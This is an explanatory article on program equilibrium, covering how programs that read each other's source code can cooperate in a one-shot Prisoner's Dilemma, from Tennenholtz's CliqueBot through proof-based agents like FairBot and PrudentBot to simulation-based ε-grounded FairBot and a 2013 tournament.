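# Program equilibrium: how agents that read each other's source code can commit to cooperate

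## The game in which players submit programs

Program equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, meaning a definition of what counts as stable play. It applies to games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs and chooses a move for the player. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and showed that it lets two self-interested players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once.

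### A single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects, without seeing what the other does. Take these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for player 2. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Howard (1988), in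 *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that defecting is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees a player at least 0 and cooperating does not. So both players defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Talking beforehand doesn't help. Suppose player 1 promises to cooperate. If nothing enforces the promise, player 1 still gains by breaking it, and player 2 knows this. If the promise is enforced, player 2 can defect, knowing that player 1 will cooperate, and collect 3. Player 1 wants to offer a conditional promise, which van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program Equilibrium* (a later paper that shares Tennenholtz's main title), phrase as "I'll cooperate if he will".

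Giving that sentence a definite meaning is surprisingly hard. If both players commit to copying whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the commitments, and nothing decides between them, as Kalai et al. (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem*. If one player commits to copying and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fits. Making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, rather than on the other player's action, avoids both problems. Programs suit this well because their text exists before they run.

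### Programs as instructions and as files

A program is both a set of instructions for a machine to carry out and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare with other files. Tennenholtz takes this observation from John von Neumann's 1945 draft report on the EDVAC, an early computer, and applies it to game theory.

A program game is built on an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, called the base game. Each player's choice in the program game is a program, written in an agreed language and submitted to a shared computer. The computer runs the programs, each of which can read the text of all the others. Each program outputs an action of the base game, or a probability for each action, and the players receive the base game's payoffs for the result. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs, one per player,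 in which no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both would rather have both disks open than both closed, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open. A naive program would just name one of the two actions, while a less naive one could look at the other program before choosing.

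For the payoffs to be defined, every program must halt and choose an action, whatever programs it faces. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a language without loops, and assigns a very bad payoff to any player whose program fails to determine an action. The code that the other programs read must also be the code that runs, which the shared computer is assumed to guarantee.

A program also needs a way to refer to its own text. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in name for that text. In a language without one, a program can carry a quoted copy of its own instructions and check that the opponent's text consists of those instructions followed by the same quotation. Programmers call this trick quining. Howard printed a working example in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and a final END.

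### CliqueBot

The program behind Tennenholtz's first theorem is very short:

```
if the opponent's text is identical to my text:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) give the name CliqueBot to a program that cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each program compares the two files, finds no difference and cooperates, so each player earns 2. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects. Player 2 then earns 0 by defecting, −1 by cooperating, or something in between on average by randomising. Switching therefore earns player 2 at most 0, less than the 2 from submitting CliqueBot. The same is true for player 1, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, and its outcome is mutual cooperation.

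This is consistent with the earlier argument for defecting. Against any given action, defecting still gives a payoff 1 higher, but a player who changes programs also changes what the opponent's program does. To get 3, player 2 would need a program that defects while CliqueBot cooperates with it. No such program exists, because CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, and those programs cooperate back. CliqueBot is therefore unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

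Howard gives two answers to the objection that two players with the same program are really a single player and so face no dilemma. First, the programs could compare only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. Second, one could write two different programs, P and Q, such that P cooperates only with Q and Q only with P, so neither cooperates with a copy of itself. The second answer seems more convincing because it doesn't rely on the programs being alike. Each program's action depends on the other's text, which is enough to leave a player who deviates worse off.

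Letting players submit programs adds cooperative equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If both players submit DefectBot, the program that defects without looking at its input, neither can affect the other's action by switching programs, so switching to a program that cooperates would only lower that player's own payoff by 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that if a base game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, then programs that play those actions unconditionally form a program equilibrium.

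Howard gives a reason to think that CliqueBot would do well in a mixed field of programs. He imagines a tournament with five copies of each program, in which every entrant plays every other once. With the payoffs above, each DefectBot scores 0, and each CliqueBot scores 8 from its four games against its copies. A lone CliqueBot among DefectBots would also score 0, and two CliqueBots would each outscore the DefectBots.

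### Who found it first

The program now called CliqueBot is much older than its name. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, and should therefore both cooperate. Howard wanted a version of this argument that did not rely on an undefined notion of rationality. He took up the economist Ken Binmore's proposal to study players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

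Howard called his self-recognising program MIRROR. Just before his paper went to press, he discovered that R. Preston McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Ariel Rubinstein presented the idea again in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, where he treated the pair of programs as an equilibrium and extended the construction to other two-player games. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld credits McAfee and Howard with the first cooperative programs, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with general theorems about the payoffs such programs can sustain.

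### Which payoffs an equilibrium can reach

Tennenholtz's second theorem covers any finite game with any number of players, and it needs two definitions. A list of payoffs, one per player, is *feasible* if the players can reach it on average through some choice of strategies, where each may randomise but all do so independently. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

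$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, s_{-i}).$$

Here $a_i$ is player $i$'s action, $s_{-i}$ denotes the other players' strategies, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest thing an opponent can do is defect, and the best response earns 0, so both players' minimax payoffs are 0.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states that payoffs are achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if they are feasible and give every player at least the minimax payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after similar theorems about repeated games. Players in a repeated game enforce an arrangement by threatening to punish deviations in later rounds, while programs can include the threat in a single play of the game.

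The proof is CliqueBot writ large. Choose the strategies that the players are supposed to follow. For each player, also work out the strategies by which the others would hold that player to the minimax payoff. Put all of this into one program and have every player submit it. The program then runs as follows:

1. It compares each other player's text with its own.
2. If some player's text differs, it plays its own part in the punishment of that player and stops.
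3. If all the texts match, it looks up which player it is acting for and plays that player's part in the agreed arrangement.

When everyone submits this program, they all follow the arrangement. If one player submits anything else, every other program detects the difference and punishes the deviator, who then gets at most the minimax payoff. The arrangement gives each player at least that much, so deviating gains nothing. In a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, because the player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays whichever strategy secures that payoff.

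The punishment might hurt the punishers too, but they don't have to decide to carry it out, because their programs are already running by then. When there are more than two players, a group that switches programs together could still profit, because a Nash equilibrium guards only against a single player switching. Tennenholtz and Dov Monderer later looked for program equilibria that withstand such coalitions.

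### An unequal bargain

Nothing in the theorem requires the arrangement to be fair. Suppose that player 1 is to cooperate always and player 2 is to cooperate with probability 1/2. Player 1 then earns 2 half of the time and −1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Player 2 earns 2 half of the time and 3 the other half, which averages 2.5. Both can submit this program:

```
if the opponent's text differs from mine:
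    defect
else if I am player 1:
    cooperate
else:
    cooperate with probability 1/2, otherwise defect
```

Player 1 gets only 0.5, but any other program would bring it at most 0. Player 2 would lose even more by switching, since it would also get at most 0. So this is a program equilibrium, like the pair of CliqueBots.

Other equilibria favour player 2 even more. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability $q$, player 1 earns $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$, which is at least 0 when $q$ is at least 1/3. At $q = 1/3$, player 1 earns 0 and player 2 earns about 2.67. A mirror-image set of equilibria favours player 1. In others, both players earn less than they could. For example, each earns 1 if both cooperate with probability 1/2, and a suitable program makes this an equilibrium too.

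The theorem therefore does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach. The players can also now disagree about which program to submit. If player 1 submits CliqueBot and player 2 submits the program above, the texts differ, so both programs defect and both players get 0. Both players would have got more if they had agreed on either program. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the parties to choose the same contract if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. That seems right for two people in an office. But if the players need to talk first, the programs do not replace negotiation, at least when the players disagree about the split.

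Kalai and colleagues also extend the range of reachable payoffs. They replace programs with commitment devices, which also include lawyers and contracts, and let each player choose to play the base game without any commitment. In one of their games, independent randomising limits the payoffs two players can reach. Each player chooses to fight or to relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. The natural bargain is to toss a coin for the 10, which gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomise independently cannot do this, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. Their best equal payoff is 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8.

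The remedy is a lottery that the players control jointly. Each picks a device that contains a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers, and the fractional part of the sum decides who fights. If either player draws uniformly, the result is uniform, so the other cannot bias it. If the devices name different bargains, each falls back on its owner's punishment strategy. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, attribute the difference from Tennenholtz to when randomisation happens. His programs may randomise while they run, whereas Kalai and colleagues have the players randomise when they choose their devices. This change makes every individually rational payoff in a two-player game reachable, including those that need coordinated randomisation.

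### One character out of place

All of Tennenholtz's equilibria depend on the players submitting exactly the same text. If two players submit CliqueBots that are identical except for an extra space that doesn't affect how the program runs, the texts no longer match. Both programs then defect, and both players get 0 instead of 2.

Howard had already noticed that extra spaces would make otherwise identical programs defect against each other. He foresaw a population split into types that cooperate internally but defect against each other over minute differences, and remarked that this is "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues wrote that a world of such programs would amount to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". This could happen even to careful players, because two groups of programmers who had the same good idea separately would almost certainly write it down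 differently.

An obvious repair is to give the program a list of acceptable texts. But then its author has to know the other programs in advance and make sure that each will cooperate back, so all the judgement about whom to trust happens outside the program. Van der Hoek and colleagues attribute the problem to comparing source texts, since many different texts can define the same program. They regard a general test for identical behaviour as unrealistic in a practical programming language, even though behaviour is what a player cares about. But CliqueBot would only need to establish that the opponent will cooperate, either by proving it or by running the opponent's program.

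## Cooperating on proof of the other program's behaviour

A program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, which CliqueBot cannot do. If the opponent is searching for the same kind of proof, each program's action depends on what it can prove about the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines the outcome of many such encounters.

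### Löb's theorem

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians code programs and proofs as numbers, so a claim about a program's output, or about whether a proof exists, becomes a claim about arithmetic. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes the statement "PA proves $\varphi$", which people make about PA from outside, from the sentence $\Box\varphi$ ("it is provable that $\varphi$"), which states that some number codes a PA proof of $\varphi$. The sentence $\Box\varphi$ belongs to PA's own language, so it can appear inside a PA proof.

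One might expect PA to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ ("if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$") for every sentence $\varphi$. Löb's theorem implies that it does so only for sentences it already proves:

> If PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then PA proves $\varphi$.

So to prove a sentence $\varphi$ in PA, it is enough to prove in PA that if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ holds. When $\varphi$ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless PA is inconsistent.

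The proof, which Critch and colleagues summarise in words, relies on a sentence $\Psi$ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Logicians know how to construct such sentences.

1. Suppose that $\Psi$ is provable. Then PA proves "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". It also proves that $\Psi$ is provable, because PA can check any given proof. So PA proves $\varphi$.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, which gives $\Box\Psi \to \Box\varphi$.
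3. By assumption PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so it proves $\Box\Psi \to \varphi$.
4. That is what $\Psi$ states, so PA has now proved $\Psi$.
5. Hence PA proves $\Box\Psi$, and by step 3 it proves $\varphi$.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with me":
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

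FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only true statements. Whenever FairBot cooperates, PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so it looks as if both could equally well find no proof and defect. Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that programs of this kind cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give a proof that also covers two FairBots whose source code differs. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

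1. PA proves $\Box B \to A$, because the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of $B$.
2. PA proves $\Box A \to B$, for the same reason with the programs exchanged.
3. PA proves $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$, because a proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each.
4. Together these lines give $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A \wedge B$. Both FairBots cooperate.

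The proof doesn't depend on the two programs having identical text, so they can differ in spacing or even programming language, as long as PA can verify the first two lines. The pair is also a program equilibrium, because a player who switched programs could get more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens.

The argument for mutual cooperation has no counterpart for mutual defection. FairBot defects when no proof of cooperation exists, and PA cannot prove that a statement has no proof in PA, because that would also prove PA's consistency.

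### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect, and think that people who disagree are picturing CooperateBot as a trusting person. They offer the counterexample of a cold virus. Someone with a cold could go out and infect others, and the virus could mutate into something that puts its host in hospital. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus "cooperates" by staying mild, yet nobody feels obliged to spread it in return. They admit the example is facetious, but it shows that cooperating with everything that happens to be harmless is not obviously a virtue.

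Their remedy, PrudentBot, makes two checks:

```
if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with me"
and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot":
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The second check tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on which program it is playing against. Some check of this kind is unavoidable because FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Such a program therefore cannot distinguish them using only proofs about how they play against it.

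FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*, programs whose action depends only on what can be proved about how the opponent plays against them and against simpler modal agents. The outcome between two modal agents can be calculated without searching for proofs. Each statement gets a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and $\Box\varphi$ is true at level $n$ if $\varphi$ is true at every level below $n$. There are no levels below 0, so every $\Box\varphi$ is true at level 0, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. Each truth value eventually stops changing, and the final values give the agents' actual play.

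| Level | FairBot's action against FairBot | FairBot's action against DefectBot | PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| 1 | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| 2 | cooperate | defect | defect |
| 3 and above | cooperate | defect | defect |

Two FairBots cooperate at level 0 because every $\Box$ statement is true there. At level 1, each has cooperated at the only lower level, so both cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at every higher level.

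FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. But DefectBot defects at level 0, so the statement "it is provable that DefectBot cooperates" is false from level 1 on, and FairBot defects at those levels.

PrudentBot's first check succeeds against CooperateBot at every level. Its second check is the statement $\Box(\text{PA is consistent} \to \text{CooperateBot defects against DefectBot})$. At level 0 PA counts as inconsistent, so the implication inside the box is true. From level 1 on PA counts as consistent and CooperateBot still doesn't defect, so the implication is false. A boxed statement is true at a level if the statement inside the box is true at all lower levels, so the second check succeeds at levels 0 and 1 but fails from level 2 on, and PrudentBot therefore defects.

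The same calculation shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a PA proof fails, and PA cannot prove that such a search fails. At level 0, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so "it is provable in PA that FairBot defects against DefectBot" is false from level 1 on. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies. The extra axiom excludes level 0, so the check succeeds at every level and PrudentBot cooperates with both.

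### Why there is no best program

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to calling any such program optimal.

An opponent can punish any trait. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards behaviour that a sensible program avoids. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

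Whether a program can be exploited also depends on which opponents it might face. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents, it behaves exactly like FairBot, and none of them can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only when its opponent's source code is identical to FairBot's would exploit JustBot.

Finally, mutual cooperation can fail because an opponent defects at the early levels. WaitFairBot$_K$ defects at every level up to $K$ and then behaves like FairBot. Its defection at level 0 makes FairBot defect from level 1 on, so WaitFairBot$_K$ keeps defecting after level $K$. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot likewise fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot$_K$ once $K$ is large enough.

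The second and third obstacles seem to matter less in practice, because few people would write JustBot or WaitFairBot. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough against the programs one might expect to meet, and they leave open whether some weaker notion of optimality would work.

### Searches that end

No computer can run FairBot as defined, because it would have to search infinitely many proofs before defecting. DupocBot($k$), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches only proofs of at most $k$ characters. This limit seems to rule out cooperation between two copies, because a proof that one copy cooperates would apparently have to contain a proof that the other does, and so on until the characters ran out. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies would do, around 95% guessed that the search would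 fail and the programs would defect.

The guess is wrong, because of a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. It appeared in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) and, in its published form, in Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. Let $p[k]$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $\Box_{f(k)}\,p[k]$ mean that $p[k]$ has a proof of at most $f(k)$ characters, where $f$ is a computable function. Suppose that for some $k_1$ the proof system proves

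$$\forall k > k_1:\quad \Box_{f(k)}\,p[k] \to p[k], \qquad \text{where } f(k) \succ \mathcal{E}(O(\lg k)).$$

Then there is a threshold $k_2$ such that the system proves $p[k]$ for all $k > k_2$.

In the condition on $f$, $\lg k$ is the base-2 logarithm of $k$, roughly the number of binary digits in $k$. $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much longer a proof becomes when the system writes out a verification of it, and $\succ$ means "eventually exceeds every constant multiple of". If the length of a verification is proportional to the length of the proof, $f(k)$ only has to eventually exceed every constant multiple of $\lg k$. The 2022 restatement by Critch and colleagues is looser than the original condition, since it requires only that $f(k)$ exceed some constant multiple of $\lg k$.

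For DupocBot, $p[k]$ is the statement "DupocBot($k$) cooperates with DupocBot($k$)" and $f(k) = k$, which grows faster than $\lg k$. If $p[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, DupocBot($k$) finds it and cooperates, which makes $p[k]$ true. The proof system can verify this implication, so the theorem applies and the two copies cooperate for every large enough $k$. The self-referring sentence $\Psi$ in Löb's proof replaces the endless nesting of proofs.

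No one yet knows how large $k$ must be. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can require, given the length of a proof of its hypothesis. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a usable value for $k$. Running time is a separate obstacle, since trying every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order, and that two programs that both tried the known proof of cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. That works for programs whose programmers foresaw the encounter, but it doesn't show how quickly a program could find a proof about an unfamiliar opponent.

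### The benefit of the doubt

CupodBot($k$) reverses DupocBot's default by cooperating unless it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent defects. If its proof system is sound, it never defects against a cooperator. When $k$ is too small, it cooperates even with DefectBot. CupodBot(10), for example, gets −1 against DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. With a billion characters, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

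Yet two CupodBots with a large $k$ defect against each other. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with cooperation and defection swapped. A short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. Two CupodBots, which cooperate by default, therefore get 0 each, while two DupocBots, which defect by default, get 2 each.

Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* argues that, if the proof searches have no limit, the match between CIMCIC and DupocBot doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC cooperates only after finding a proof, and anyone can check that proof, so if CIMCIC cooperates, its cooperation is provable, and DupocBot will cooperate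 too. This reasoning is itself a proof that CIMCIC's cooperation implies DupocBot's, so CIMCIC cooperates, and therefore so does DupocBot. The paper offers five constructions of this kind, but its author later doubted that they avoid Löb's theorem.

Critch and colleagues ended their paper with ten open problems. Three were to find the outcome of a single match: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Three more were to write a DupocBot that runs on an ordinary computer, a PrudentBot with limited searches, and a program for a dilemma with a third action even more tempting than defecting. Another three were to find a more direct proof of Löb's theorem, a general method for tracking proof lengths, and an algorithm that outputs how long a search each program needs. The remaining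 problem was to determine when a population containing DupocBots would evolve to reward cooperation that is easy to verify.

### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, so by symmetry their actions should be opposite, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. However, they noticed a gap in this argument. The exchange does not change the proof checker, where a statement about cooperating might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defecting.

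Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They added two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. They also arranged for the exchange to turn the system's name for DupocBot into its name for CupodBot. The rest is short:

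1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects.
2. Exchanging the actions turns either statement into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect although DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. This is impossible in a sound system.
4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects by default and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates by default and gets −1.

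Unlike the results from Löb's theorem, this one holds at every $k$.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of those lines prove what earlier work had assumed, that the proof system can verify its own proofs with a bounded amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work was proportional to the proof's length. The Lean proof gives a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for DupocBot to cooperate with itself.

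The work also showed that DIMCID defects against every program when $k$ is large, correcting Critch and colleagues, who had given DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise with mutual cooperation as the answer. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the "if" part would be false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect. This settles its match with DupocBot as mutual defection.

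### Proving that a search fails

The remaining cases are undecided for the same reason, which CupodTrollBot illustrates. This program defects if it proves that its opponent is CupodBot and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, its search for a proof fails, so it cooperates. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove, within $k$ characters, that CupodTrollBot's search of up to $k$ characters fails.

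A proof that a search fails may not fit within that search's own length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that it defects, and otherwise defects. Its search must fail, since success would make the proved statement false, so the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would be a proof within $k$ characters that this program defects, and its search would have found it.

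Nobody knows how much longer a proof of failure must be in general. This is an open question about consistency. For any given $n$, the system can prove that no proof of length up to $n$ ends in a contradiction. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least $n^{\epsilon}$ symbols for some $\epsilon > 0$, but whether about $n$ symbols suffice is unknown. The outcome of CupodBot's match with CIMCIC depends on two questions at least as hard as this one.

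Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot that limits both of its proof searches to $k$ characters, and it still defects against CooperateBot. But to cooperate with DupocBot or with its own copy, it must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which the opponent does only because its own proof search fails. The original PrudentBot used the stronger system PA+1 for this, but a stronger system does not make the proof fit within $k$ characters. Two bounded PrudentBots cooperate if the proof fits and defect otherwise.

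## Cooperating after simulating the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running the opponent's code. The simplest program of this kind simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and copies that action. This works if only one player submits it. If player 1 does, player 2 gets 2 by submitting a program that cooperates and 0 by submitting one that defects. But if both players submit it, player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's, and so on without end, so neither program ever chooses an action.

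### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removes the endless loop with one extra instruction. The resulting program is the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against me and copy its action
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program stops at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which also stops with probability 0.05, and so on. The chain contains 1/ε = 20 program runs on average, including the first. It exceeds 100 runs about 0.6% of the time, and it ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the program it ran, so the first program cooperates too. Player 2's program starts its own chain, which ends in the same way, so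 both players cooperate and get 2.

DefectBot does badly against this program. It gets 3 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.15. More generally, suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability $p$. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$. Under the standard payoffs, a player gains 3 if the other player cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating, so the opponent's average payoff is

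$$3\bigl(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p\bigr) - p = 3\varepsilon + (2-3\varepsilon)p.$$

The opponent's payoff rises with $p$ if ε is below 2/3 and is constant if ε equals 2/3. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium whenever ε is at most 2/3. With ε = 0.05, the opponent gets 0.15 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating.

The simulated program receives the same input as the real one, so it cannot tell whether it is being simulated. An opponent therefore cannot be written to cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

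Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot can be exploited. DefectBot exploits it with probability ε, which lowers the ε-grounded FairBot's average payoff by 0.05 when ε = 0.05. Lowering ε to 0.001 would reduce this loss to 0.001, but the average chain would then contain 1,000 runs. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Oesterheld agrees that most of this back-and-forth is wasted. He suggests a compiler that detects when two programs will only call each other until one stops, and computes the result directly. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it could output "cooperate", but it would save time only in cases its programmer anticipated.

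### Tit for tat in a single play

The tit for tat strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded FairBot works similarly within a single play. When it stops simulating, it cooperates, as tit for tat does in the first round, and each simulation supplies a "previous move" to copy.

Oesterheld generalises this to other two-player games. Any repeated-game strategy that consists of an opening move and a rule for responding to the opponent's last move can be turned into a program. The program makes the opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the result. It shares properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it. For example, tit for tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round, and the corresponding program loses only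 when it makes the opening move without simulating.

A program that simulates only its opponent's last move cannot follow many repeated-game strategies, because they require more information. Grim trigger defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it depends on the whole history. Another strategy repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last moves.

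### The 2013 tournament

The idea is older than Oesterheld's paper. In 2013 a commenter on the forum LessWrong described the same program, called MimicBot, while discussing a forthcoming tournament for programs that read each other's source code. Alex Mennen ran the tournament and reported the outcome in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Of the 21 entries, Margaret Sy's won with 39 points. The top three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting.

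The tournament had only one round, so luck mattered a lot. When a reader reran it 100 times, an entry by Quinn came first with an average of 37.1 points, a MimicBot variant by selbram came second with 36.2, and Sy's entry fell to third with 35.0.

This is weak evidence for MimicBot as a way to cooperate. Selbram had added a check meant to make it defect against programs that didn't simulate their opponents properly, and MimicBot never cooperated in the original run. Most of the programs that cooperated with it would have cooperated with DefectBot too. Selbram had expected there to be many more MimicBots for it to cooperate with.

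A program that simulates its opponent lets the opponent's author decide part of its running time, a weakness that Quinn's entry exposed. The entry cooperated with CooperateBots, but against anything else it waited nine seconds and then defected. Programs had ten seconds to answer, so an opponent that ran Quinn's code twice would run out of time and score nothing.

### Why three players are harder

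With three players, the natural extension is to run both opponents' programs with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05, each run then starts 1.9 more on average, so runs multiply faster than they stop. Let $h$ be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it stops immediately or if both of the runs it starts finish, so

$$h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)h^2.$$

The solutions are $h = 1$ and $h = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability of halting cannot exceed the second value. At ε = 0.05 that is about 0.053, so the program fails to halt about 95% of the time. It halts with probability 1 only if it ignores its opponents at least half the time.

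Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to deter defection. Consider a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, while each defector keeps 2. Suppose player 1 defects and the other two programs each copy a randomly chosen opponent. At ε = 0.05, each of these two programs defects with probability about 0.90. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting but loses about 1.81 on average from the others' defections.

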